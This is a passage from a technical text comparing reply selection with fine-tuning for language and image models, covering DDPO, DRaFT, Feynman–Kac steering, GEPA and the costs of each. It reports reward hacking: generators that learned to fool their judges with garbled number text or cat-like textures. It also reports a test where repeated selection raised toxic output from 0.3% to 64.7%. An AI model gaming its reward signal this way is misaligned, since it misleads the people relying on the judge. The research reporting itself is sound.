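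Outputs alone carry less information than the teacher's probabilities, because each sampled token shows one choice and not how likely the alternatives were. If a teacher gives some reply 10% of the time, a student would need about 900 samples for that one prompt to estimate the probability with a standard error of one percentage point. Selection removes even this information, because the selected samples reflect what the judge scores highly and not how the teacher usually behaves. The student also inherits any mistakes that the judge missed.

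Hidden reasoning is a larger obstacle. If the teacher hides its reasoning and returns only a short answer, the student trains on the answer without the steps that produced it. The student can still learn the tone, the format and the house rule, which are visible in the reply, but it is much less likely to learn how to solve a difficult problem. Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning, which limits what a student can learn from Claude, whether or not that is the purpose.

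Training a student to imitate a teacher also creates the mismatch that Somerstep and colleagues describe, because the student trains on text it would not have generated itself. The firm can reduce this mismatch by first training the student on the teacher's selected samples and then running RAFT on the student's own samples.

Commercial terms often forbid customers to use a model's outputs to develop a competing model. Whether a support assistant for a single firm counts as one depends on the wording, so the firm should settle this with the provider before it collects training data. Best-of-N on the rented assistant doesn't raise the question, because it doesn't train another model.

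## Image generators, where the gradient can run through the sampler

With many image generators, a developer who has the weights can compute the gradient of an image's score through the sampler, which isn't possible with a language model because its tokens are discrete. The alternatives to selection therefore include training methods that get much more information from each score.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

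A diffusion model starts with a grid of random numbers and removes noise from it in many small steps, often 50. At each step, a neural network takes the noisy picture and the caption as input and estimates the noise. The sampler uses this estimate to produce a slightly cleaner picture. In DDIM, a common sampler, one step from xₜ to xₜ₋₁ is:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜ × ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)) / αₜ

xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁ × x̂₀ + σₜ₋₁ × ε_θ(xₜ, c, t)

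Here c is the caption, ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise, and x̂₀ is an estimate of the finished picture. The fixed numbers α and σ set how much picture and how much noise remain at each step. In the basic version of DDIM, only the starting noise is random, so the caption, the starting noise and the weights determine the picture.

A one-number "picture" shows how the gradient passes through the sampler's steps. Suppose each of two steps multiplies the number by a weight θ. With starting noise of 2 and θ = 0.5, the first step gives 1 and the second gives x₀ = 0.5. If the reward is −(x₀ − 1)², it equals −0.25, and its gradient with respect to θ is 2. Raising θ to 0.51 increases the reward by about 0.02, as the gradient predicts. Half of the gradient comes from θ's effect in the first step and half from its effect in the second.

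### Backpropagating the reward

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, apply this calculation to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Their method, DRaFT, repeats four steps:

1. Draw a caption and starting noise, and generate a picture.
2. Score the picture with a differentiable reward model.
3. Work backwards from the score, through the reward model and the denoising steps, to find the gradient for each weight.
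4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that raises the score.

The backward pass needs intermediate values from every layer at every denoising step. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) estimates that storing them all would take about a terabyte of GPU memory. Its method, AlignProp, trains only a small set of added weights (LoRA), which halves memory use. It also recomputes most of the intermediate values when needed, which reduces memory use to about 15 gigabytes. DRaFT uses the same two techniques.

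Carrying the gradient through every sampling step can make training worse. If each step magnified small changes by 10%, 50 steps would magnify them about 117-fold. Clark and colleagues found that gradients grew out of control over long chains, so they tried backpropagating through only the last few steps. They scored the results with HPSv2, a reward model trained on people's choices between pictures.

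| Denoising steps in the backward pass | HPSv2 score after training |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.270 |
| 50 (all) | 0.303 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.347 |

Training through the last step alone still changes the whole image, because the network uses the same weights at every step. A variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image, repeats the last step and combines the gradients. It learned about twice as fast and reached 0.354.

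Prabhudesai and colleagues got worse results from backpropagating through a single step than through a random number of steps between 0 and 50. The two teams therefore disagree about the best number of steps, but both had trouble with full backpropagation. Under full backpropagation, AlignProp's model began producing the same picture for every caption within two training epochs.

### Policy gradients over the steps

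Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as a decision. Their method, DDPO, uses a sampler that adds a little random noise at every step. Each step then has a bell-shaped distribution whose probabilities are easy to compute, although the probability of the whole picture is not. DDPO works as follows:

1. Generate 256 pictures and record their intermediate stages.
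2. Score the finished pictures and rescale the scores separately for each caption.
3. For each denoising step, compute the gradient of the log-probability of the change the sampler made, and multiply it by the picture's score.
4. Add up these gradients, update the weights and repeat.

DDPO uses the same policy gradient as language models, with denoising steps in place of tokens, so it needs the generator's weights but no gradient from the judge. Black and colleagues also tried an image version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trained only on the highest-scoring tenth of the pictures. DDPO did better on all three tasks, which rewarded small files, large files and aesthetic quality. The filtering method collected 10,000 pictures per round. Collecting fewer per round helped up to a point, but DDPO still did better.

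DDPO also improved results on captions the original model always failed on, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues attribute this to learning from other captions, since training on that caption alone would have produced no successes to reinforce. This resembles the Gemma result on digit puzzles.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes later work that uses DDPO to train a faster generator, which produces a picture in only a few steps. The rewards come from two preference models, HPSv2 and PickScore.

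### Selecting finished pictures, starting noise or partial pictures

The simplest kind of selection is best-of-N on finished pictures, which works exactly as it does for text and needs only an API.

Someone who can also set the starting noise can search for noise that leads to a good picture. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, compare best-of-N, which they call random search, with a local method called zero-order search:

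1. Start from one random grid of noise.
2. Draw several other grids at a fixed distance from it.
3. Generate a picture from each and score it.
4. Move to the grid that gave the best picture, then return to step 2.

*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) searches with a population of noise grids. Its most successful algorithm, CoSyNE, keeps the better grids, recombines them and makes random changes. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from a grid of 16,384 standard normal random numbers, which almost always has a Euclidean length close to 128. Grids far from this length tend to produce poor pictures, so the search has to keep the grids looking like ordinary noise. Swapping numbers between grids keeps the length about right.

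For both kinds of search, the user must be able to supply the noise itself. An API that accepts only a random seed isn't enough, because neighbouring seeds give unrelated noise.

The third approach selects among partly denoised pictures, using the preview x̂₀ to score them early. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, call their version Feynman–Kac steering. For image generation, it works as follows:

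1. Start k pictures from different noise.
2. After every 20 of the 100 denoising steps, score the preview of each picture.
3. Redraw k pictures from the current set, with probability proportional to e^(λ × highest score so far). This copies promising pictures and drops weak ones.
4. Continue denoising with fresh random noise, so that the copies diverge, and return the highest-scoring finished picture.

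With λ = 10, a picture whose best preview scored 0.5 is 7.4 times as likely to be selected in a draw as one whose best preview scored 0.3. A correction in the last round makes the final weights depend only on the finished pictures' scores. As the number of pictures k grows, their distribution approaches the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective with β = 1/λ, but four pictures are far too few to guarantee a close match.

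Repeated selection can raise the rate of a rare output by more than N times, which best-of-N cannot do. As a safety test, Singhal and colleagues tried to elicit toxic language from a text diffusion model that produced it in 0.3% of samples. Repeated selection among eight samples raised the rate to 64.7%, while best-of-8 could have raised it to at most 2.4%.

Derivative-free value guidance, or SVDD, selects more aggressively, drawing several candidates at each denoising step and continuing only from the one with the highest estimated reward. Singhal and colleagues point out that this reduces variety, because all the surviving candidates descend from the same partial picture. Early previews can also be too blurry to judge well. According to *TTS-VAR* (2025), some later work makes each preview clearer by running several denoising steps.

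| Method | Access to the generator | Gradient it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Finished pictures | None |
| Zero-order and evolutionary search | Choice of starting noise | None |
| Feynman–Kac steering, SVDD | Control of intermediate steps | None |
| DDPO | Weights | Log-probability of each step |
| DRaFT, AlignProp | Weights | Reward, through the sampler |

Some image generators instead produce a picture one token at a time, like a language model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes ScalingAR, a selection method for such models. ScalingAR uses the model's uncertainty about the next token to drop unpromising pictures before they are complete, so it needs access to token probabilities and control over generation.

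### Comparing the methods

When the reward is differentiable and a developer has the model's weights, backpropagation raises the reward much faster than a policy gradient does. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method for 100 epochs and tested the resulting models on new captions. They used two rewards, an aesthetic score from 1 to 10 and HPSv2.

| Model | Aesthetic score, new animals | HPSv2, new captions |
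|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.64 | 2.86 |
| DDPO | 6.82 | 2.93 |
| AlignProp | 8.71 | 3.32 |

On the same four GPUs, AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 2.8 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours. The untrained model already scored 2.74 on the training captions, so the speedup may not hold for larger gains. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximized aesthetic scores more than 200 times as fast as DDPO. They used a corrected DDPO run because the original run had a bug in its reward.

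Selection does well against other trained models. Singhal and colleagues used ImageReward, a model of human preferences, to choose among four pictures, and compared the results with those of publicly available models fine-tuned with DPO. The table gives scores on GenEval, a separate test of whether pictures match their captions.

| Generator | One picture | One picture after DPO | Best-of-4 | Steering with four pictures |
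|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

A DDPO-trained version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.437, slightly below the untrained model's 0.441, while best-of-4 from the untrained model reached 0.546. These comparisons use four samples for selection but only one from each trained model. The trained models had learned from signals other than ImageReward, so the results don't show what training on ImageReward would have achieved. Training and selection also worked well together, since steering the DPO-trained SDXL raised its score to 0.676.

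Singhal and colleagues also tested a method that uses ImageReward's gradient during generation without changing the weights. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gradient guidance took 20 seconds per picture and scored 0.45 on GenEval. Steering with four pictures took 8.1 seconds and scored 0.54. Using both took 55 seconds and scored 0.56.

The comparison by Clark and colleagues favours training over selection. They tested their models against several alternatives, including picking the best of 16 pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and DRaFT-LV achieved the highest HPSv2 score. But HPSv2 was also the reward used to train DRaFT-LV. Backpropagation is very good at raising the score it trains on, so this result is compatible with that of Singhal and colleagues, who measured a different score and compared selection with weaker training methods.

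The evidence on noise search is mixed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Jajal and colleagues ran 15 rounds of 16 pictures each. CoSyNE's best pictures averaged 1.61 on ImageReward, compared with 1.46 for zero-order search and 1.41 for random search. A method that optimized the starting noise by gradient reached only 0.71 in 15 steps, but it worked on one picture at a time. Jajal and colleagues accept that gradient methods will do better given enough time. CoSyNE's advantage over random search almost disappeared on PixArt-α, a model designed to generate pictures in few steps. On FLUX.1-dev, a stronger generator, Ma and colleagues found that random search did better overall than zero-order search. They suggest that local search has to use part of its compute to improve mediocre starting points.

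### Why the gradient is fast and what it exploits

DDPO learns from one number per image, the score. Selection uses even less information, only the order of the scores. For a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the gradient of the reward contains 786,432 numbers, which show how to change every pixel to raise the score.

The same detailed gradient information can also train a generator to exploit a judge's mistakes. Clark and colleagues showed this by deliberately training a generator to draw animals, such as a mouse, that an image classifier would label as a cat. The pictures kept the animals' shapes but acquired cat-like textures.

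Similar problems also arise unintentionally. When Clark and colleagues trained an image generator for aesthetic quality, the pictures improved at first and then became nearly identical. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the units in the judge didn't prevent this, and adding a reward for variety didn't solve it satisfactorily either. Another model learned to add detail even when the caption asked for a simple drawing.

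Much of the improvement is also specific to the reward model used in training. Training DRaFT-LV on PickScore raised its HPSv2 score from 0.270 to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly. Part of that gap arises because the two reward models measure different things. Clark and colleagues found that scaling down the added weights after training limited overfitting to one reward model better than stopping early or adding a KL penalty.

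The higher scores partly reflect better pictures, not just exploitation of the reward. People preferred the quality of AlignProp's pictures to the untrained model's in 79% of responses and to DDPO's in 82%, with about 500 responses per question.

A generator can also learn to exploit a judge when training doesn't use the judge's gradient. Black and colleagues used DDPO to train an image generator, rewarding it when a vision-language model's description of a picture matched a caption such as "six turtles". The generator learned to add garbled text resembling the number to its pictures, including "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

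Selection has a milder version of the problem. Ma and colleagues used FLUX.1-dev to generate pictures for 200 captions, with enough computation to choose from about 96 pictures per caption. They tried three judges, separately and together, and had Gemini 1.5 Flash grade the chosen pictures. The aesthetic judge scores only how a picture looks, and CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the caption.

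| Judge that chose the picture | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic judge | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
| All three, by average rank | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |

Selecting pictures for either attractiveness or caption match slightly worsened the other. Gemini's grade rose in every case, most when the three judges were combined. Ma and colleagues argue that selection avoids a total collapse in quality because the original model could have produced every selected picture. This protects the quality of individual pictures but not the variety of a collection. In their tests on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, choosing the pictures that a classifier scored highest reduced variety more as the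 search grew.

### Rewards that have no gradient

Some useful scores have no gradient to backpropagate. JPEG file size is one example, because compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change in a picture may leave the size unchanged or make it jump. Clark and colleagues instead wrote a differentiable version of JPEG and rewarded pictures that changed little when compressed by a fixed amount. This produces simple pictures but doesn't measure file size directly. Developers can also train a differentiable model to predict the score, as LaSRO does according to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), but the generator can then exploit errors in that prediction.

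Selection can use file size directly. If the help-desk firm wanted illustrations with small file sizes for its web pages, it could generate several and keep the smallest acceptable one. In Jajal and colleagues' experiments, the smallest file averaged 66.9 kilobytes with random search and 39.5 with CoSyNE. Another evolutionary algorithm reached 18.3 kilobytes, but many of its pictures left out important parts of the caption, so the firm would need to check the content as well as the size.

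DDPO can also train on file size, which has no gradient. A developer who has the weights can therefore still fine-tune a model on such a reward, but not by backpropagating through it directly.

A person's choice has no gradient either. Training by backpropagation therefore needs a neural network that predicts the choice, such as ImageReward, and inherits that network's mistakes. Selection doesn't need the network, because an employee at the firm can pick the best of four pictures. Picking by hand becomes impractical for a large search, and even more so for training, since the corrected DDPO run used 50,000 scores to reach an aesthetic score of 7.4.

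Chemists who use diffusion models to design molecules can score them with docking programs, which simulate how well a molecule binds to a protein. These scores often have no usable gradient. *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding* (2024) introduced SVDD, which can use docking scores directly to choose between partly generated molecules. If each simulation takes a lot of computation, a learned model can predict the score instead, and that model doesn't have to be differentiable. A chemist who receives only finished molecules can still run the docking program on each one and keep the best.

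## What selection costs in samples, computation and money

A chemist who keeps the best of 16 molecules has to generate all 16 and run a docking simulation on each, then repeat both steps for the next protein. Someone who fine-tunes the generator does most of the computation in advance, during training. A fair comparison has to count samples drawn, scores obtained and training computation separately.

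A method that saves one resource can use more of another. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm needs few scores but many samples. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning saves training computation but may need more samples to learn the same thing. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared it with GRPO using the same number of samples for both methods, and GRPO scored 8.4 and 9.2 percentage points higher on two sets of counting problems.

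### RAFT's tally

Dong and colleagues put sampling and training into one number when they compared RAFT with PPO on film reviews:

cost = forward passes × 1 + backward passes × 2

Suppose a forward pass, which runs the model on one reply, takes one unit of computation, and training on a reply takes two units per epoch (one run through the data). Generating one reply to each of 64 prompts takes 64 units, and training on all of them for four epochs takes 64 × 4 × 2 = 512, for a total of 576. Training on only the best eight replies takes 8 × 4 × 2 = 64 units, which reduces the total to 128. Dong and colleagues accept that dropping most samples makes RAFT less sample-efficient, but they point out that it requires fewer backward passes, which take more computation than forward passes.

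They used this tally because comparing the training times of RAFT and PPO would have been unfair. Generating replies in batches sped up RAFT but made the estimate of PPO's KL penalty unstable.

The tally omits scoring, which matters little when the judge is a small sentiment classifier but a lot when it is a docking program or a person. It also omits the extra networks that PPO runs and the forward pass before each backward pass in training. Counting those forward passes would raise 576 to 832.

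By the same tally, best-of-16 draws 16 samples per message and reaches 576 after 36 messages. A full training run contains many batches, but its sampling stops when training ends, while best-of-16 draws another 16 samples for every new message.

### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Best-of-N starts over with each prompt, so the help desk needs as many samples for the millionth message as for the first. A weight update carries over to new prompts, as it did for Gemma on Qu's digit puzzles. Stronger selection also requires more samples, and the number grows exponentially with the KL divergence.

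Let F be the one-off cost of fine-tuning, g the cost of generating a reply and s the cost of scoring it. Best-of-N costs N × (g + s) per query, and the tuned model costs g. The difference is (N − 1) × g + N × s, so the number of queries at which fine-tuning has paid for itself is

Q = F / [(N − 1) × g + N × s]

Suppose fine-tuning costs $2,000, a reply costs one cent, a score costs a tenth of a cent, and N is 16. Selection then adds 15 cents for generation and 1.6 cents for scoring per query, so the break-even point is about 12,000 queries. A help desk that answers 500 messages a day would reach it in 24 days. The table shows how the break-even point changes with the assumptions.

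| Change to the example | Break-even number of queries |
|---|---|
| None | 12,000 |
| N = 4 | 59,000 |
| N = 64 | 2,900 |
| Each score costs one cent | 6,500 |
| The tuned model costs two cents per call | 12,800 |
| N = 4, and the tuned model costs two cents per call | 83,000 |

The formula assumes that the tuned model costs the same per call as the original. A higher price hardly matters at N = 16, but at N = 2 selection costs only 2.2 cents per message, so a tuned model that costs more than that per message never pays for itself.

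The formula also assumes that a single reply from the tuned model is as good as the best of N from the original, which is harder to satisfy. In the RAFT experiments, the trained model's single replies scored well below the best of eight from the starting model. N should therefore be the number of samples at which selection matches the tuned model. If four samples are enough to match it, the break-even point is 59,000 queries, even if the firm had planned to draw 16.

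The firm may also have to pay for fine-tuning more than once. If it changes its house rule, it has to tune the model again, while selection needs only a new judge. The provider may also retire the tuned model. If a model remained available for only ten days, as could happen to a GPT-4.1 model tuned in early January 2027, the firm would need about 1,200 messages a day to recover $2,000.

To use current prices, a customer can calculate g from the provider's price list:

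g = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Providers generally bill hidden reasoning as output, so with a reasoning model g can be many times an estimate based on the length of the visible reply. Best-of-N multiplies g by N.

### Waiting time, caching and batches

A customer can send all N requests at once, so best-of-16 doesn't take 16 times as long as one reply. But the selector has to wait for the slowest reply. If replies take anywhere from 4 to 12 seconds, with every time equally likely, one reply takes 8 seconds on average and the slowest of 16 takes 11.5. The judge then needs time to score them. The help desk also can't show a reply word by word as the assistant writes it, because the selector can't choose one until the judge has scored them all.

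Prompt caching reduces the cost of input but not output. The provider stores its processed version of a prompt and charges less when another request begins with the same text, as all N requests do. Suppose the one-cent reply costs 0.4 cents for input and 0.6 cents for output, and cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. Sixteen replies then cost 10.6 cents instead of 16, and the break-even point rises to about 18,000 queries. Sending all 16 requests at once may lose the saving, because a request can use the stored prompt only after an earlier request has processed it.

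Mahmud and colleagues point out that many APIs also charge much less for requests sent in batches. Providers usually return batch results later, so batching is better suited to searching for a good prompt than to answering live messages. Their method found good combinations of prompt and N with 5,000 calls, which would cost $50 at one cent per call, before any discount.

### Drawing fewer samples

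The simplest way to save is to use a smaller N. At the help desk, going from one sample to 16 raises compliance from 10% to 81% and costs 16.6 cents more per message, or about 23 cents for each additional compliant reply. Going from 16 to 32 raises compliance to 97%, but each additional compliant reply costs $1.17. At that price, it might be cheaper to have an employee correct the remaining failures.

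With a pass-or-fail check, the firm can stop as soon as a reply passes. If it draws one reply at a time, up to 16, it needs 8.1 draws on average and gets the same 81% compliance. The break-even point for fine-tuning rises to about 25,000 queries. Drawing four at a time takes 9.5 draws on average but at most four rounds of waiting. Stopping early requires only finished outputs and a check whose passes the firm trusts.

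A reward model's scores usually have no such threshold. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *ABoN*, instead divide a fixed number of samples among a batch of prompts:

1. Draw a few replies to each prompt and score them.
2. Use the scores to estimate how rewards are distributed for each prompt.
3. Calculate how much one more sample would be expected to raise each prompt's best score, and give the sample to the prompt with the largest gain.
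4. Repeat step 3 until the budget runs out, then draw all of these samples together.

In their example, a sample succeeds 95% of the time on one prompt and 5% of the time on another, and the budget is 50 samples. Drawing 25 for each prompt solves 1.72 of the two on average. Drawing ten for each and then giving the other 30 to a prompt that is still unsolved raises the average to 1.87.

Real prompts differ less than this. Raman and colleagues tested 12 combinations of language model and reward model on 50 batches of prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions. Their method remained competitive with dividing a 20% larger budget equally, which amounts to saving about a sixth of the samples. It needs only outputs, scores and two rounds of calls. But they designed it for small batches of prompts with a large budget for each, so a help desk that draws 16 replies to one message at a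 time has less to gain.

The firm can also save money by abandoning weak replies before they are complete. If it scores 16 replies when each is a quarter finished and continues only the best four, it generates as much text as seven complete replies. But if the judge can't yet tell good openings from bad ones, the firm pays for seven replies and gets the quality of best-of-4. The firm needs an API that either continues partial replies or sends text as the model writes it and lets the customer cancel. With a model that hides its reasoning, much of the cost may come before the first visible word, which leaves little to save.

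A small model can also write the first drafts. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, do this for each step of a solution:

1. The small model writes several candidates for the next step.
2. A reward model that can judge unfinished solutions scores them.
3. The program adjusts each score for how likely the candidate is under the large model and picks one by a soft draw.
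4. If the adjusted score of that candidate reaches a threshold, the program keeps it. Otherwise the large model writes its own candidates, and the program selects among those.

The adjusted score is r + β × log(π_large / π_small), where β is the strength of the penalty. If a candidate is twice as likely under the large model as under the small one, its weight in the draw doubles. This correction lets drafts from the small model approximate the ideal solution for the large one.

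On mathematics and science questions, the method was more accurate than soft best-of-N with the small model and, in some settings, soft best-of-N with the large one. It reduced waiting time by up to 28%. Geuter and colleagues ran each model on its own GPU, so the saving in time doesn't imply an equal saving in money. They didn't compare it with ordinary speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens for a large one to check, because that technique works poorly when a system generates many replies at once.

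Their method needs log-probabilities from both models and the ability to continue a partial reply. A customer who can get only finished replies can use a simpler version, which draws complete replies from a cheap model and calls the expensive one if the judge scores none of them above a threshold. It has no correction towards the expensive model, so its quality depends on the judge and the threshold.

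### Selecting prompts instead of replies

Rewriting the prompt also leaves the weights unchanged, but the cost of the search comes mostly in advance, as with fine-tuning. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared a search over prompts directly with GRPO. They counted rollouts, where one rollout means running the system on one task and scoring the result. GEPA works as follows:

1. Score the starting prompt on a validation set.
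2. Choose a prompt from the pool, favouring those that have the best score on many individual validation tasks.
3. Run it on three training tasks and collect the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
4. Have a language model read this record and rewrite the prompt.
5. Test the new prompt on the same three tasks. If it does better, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.
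6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Selecting prompts by their scores on individual tasks keeps a prompt that is mediocre overall but solves something the others don't. When Agrawal and colleagues instead always rewrote the prompt with the best average, the gain over four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

"GEPA: Reflective Prompt Evolution Can Outperform Reinforcement Learning" compares GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, using Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. HotpotQA asks questions that require several Wikipedia articles, HoVer requires finding the articles needed to check a claim, and IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions about its output. In PUPA, the system must use an outside model without revealing a user's private details. The other two tasks test mathematics.

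| Task | Before | GRPO, 24,000 rollouts | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored higher than GRPO on five of the six tasks, but GRPO scored clearly higher on the AIME. By RAFT's tally, GRPO's 24,000 rollouts count as at least 72,000 units and GEPA's count as 3,936 on average, excluding the model that rewrites the prompts.

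The paper's headline figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" than GRPO comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts, although the search continued to 3,593. Over the full searches, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO. In one respect, the comparison understates GEPA's savings, because most of its counted rollouts were for validation, while GRPO's 24,000 were all for training and exclude its validation checks.

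GEPA also works on closed models. It raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, and the experiments on all six tasks cost $86, or about $14 per task. At the help desk's prices, $14 covers the extra samples for best-of-16 on about 86 messages. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average to 62.0, so a firm could run most of the search on a cheaper model. But a longer prompt adds to the input cost of every later query.

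### Why GEPA needed fewer rollouts

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three possible explanations for results like these: a more efficient search, richer feedback, and differences in the behaviour each method can produce. GEPA received much richer feedback than GRPO. On HotpotQA, its feedback included which articles the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the saving comes from avoiding gradients.

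The starting prompts also left a lot of room for improvement. The one for HotpotQA's second search listed only the input and output fields. GEPA's version included an instruction to look for articles missing from the first search's results. MIPROv2, an older prompt optimizer, used roughly as many rollouts as GEPA and averaged 47.8, only about a point below GRPO. On these tasks, better instructions seem to have helped more than this amount of training.

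Agrawal and colleagues used LoRA for GRPO, but they found a similar gap when they trained all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer. A firm that can optimize both the prompt and the weights doesn't have to choose between them. Wahi cites earlier work in which optimizing them together helped.

### Later tests of GEPA

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer reasoning models. On MATH-500, accuracy rose by 5.6 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 7.6 points for Qwen3.8-27B. Much of DeepSeek's gain came from giving answers in a form the checker accepted. On Qwen, the new prompt shortened response times but used more tokens.

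Neither model improved on HotpotQA. Giummarra and colleagues gave the models the relevant paragraphs along with distractors, whereas the system in the original test had to search for them, and GEPA could improve the search. This difference makes their finding weaker evidence against the original result.

They also show that selecting prompts on a small validation set inflates the winner's score. If k prompts are equally good and the validation set has n tasks, the best one will appear better than the starting prompt by roughly

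(σ / √n) × √(2 × ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference in score on a single task. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts and 100 tasks, this comes to 3.8 points. GEPA's winner had gained 1.3 points in validation, and it scored 0.8 points below the starting prompt on new questions.

GEPA can also fail when the budget is very small, because its first validation pass alone can take several hundred calls. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, allowed 250 calls per run, and GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 runs. Over seven tasks and five models, GEPA averaged 59.9%, compared with 59.0% for the starting prompt and 63.5% for their own method, BudgetAPO, which tests every prompt on the same 10 to 30 examples.

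More calls don't always improve results. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions in the same cases as human respondents. The prompt optimizer GEPA used about 8,000 scored calls on this task and never improved on the original prompt. On competition mathematics, *p1* (2026) found that GEPA scored close to the unmodified model.

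Simpler or modified searches may also be more efficient. *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts by repeatedly revising a single prompt. *ROMA* (2026) reports that the variant GEPA+ needed 150 scored runs on AIME 2025, compared with 560 for GEPA. In *PrefPO* (2026), GEPA had the best score among prompt optimizers on two of nine tasks. These comparisons all come from teams proposing a competing method or a variant, and they test prompt optimizers against each other, so they don't show how GEPA would compare with a stronger GRPO run.

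An optimized prompt can also make later selection less useful. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) used GEPA to improve Qwen3-8B at noughts and crosses. The model's rating rose, but among 200 games against a fixed opponent, the number of different games fell from 96 to 6. A firm that plans to draw 16 replies should therefore compare the old and new prompts at 16 draws before it pays for both methods.

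## What changes when the weights stay as they are

When the help-desk firm selects among the assistant's replies, the house rule is part of the judge, not the assistant, so the firm can change or drop the rule between messages. But selection doesn't train the assistant to follow the rule, so a reply that bypasses the judge is as likely to break it as before.

### A different preference for each request

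A judge can score several qualities separately and combine them with weights that depend on the user. Mahmud and colleagues write the value of a batch of N replies as:

value = max over the N replies of Σ wₖ × Oₖ − w_cost × total cost of the N replies

Here Oₖ is a reply's score on quality k, and wₖ is how much the user cares about that quality. Suppose one reply scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.6 and 0.9. A user who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and harmlessness 0.2 gets the first reply, because its weighted sum is 0.82 and the other's is 0.66. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 instead, the sums are 0.62 and 0.81, so the user gets the second reply.

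Mahmud and colleagues tested 27 combinations of weights and budgets on each of two real tasks, answering sensitive requests and writing summaries. On the first task, the best prompt and the best N both changed with the weights. One batch of scored replies was enough to evaluate every combination, because only the weights differed. A developer could instead train a single model that takes the weights in its prompt, but would have to choose the qualities to be weighted before training.

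The firm can withdraw a rule by deleting it from the judge. A developer who has kept the original weights can also undo fine-tuning at once, but removing just one of several rules trained in the same run usually takes another run.

A firm can also reuse a judge with a new generator. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applied the same selection method to several models that operate a computer. Choosing among ten attempts raised GPT-5 Mini's success rate from 49.8% to 60.2% and GPT-5's from 62.6% to 69.9%. The settings may not transfer as easily, because a new version of the assistant will have different coverage and different rare mistakes. The firm should therefore recheck its choice of N.

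### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can damage abilities the training data didn't cover. Earlier examples were the GRPO run that made Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming and the evolution strategy that lowered a model's everyday reasoning score. Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless data raised the rate of harmful replies by 6.5% in one class of models.

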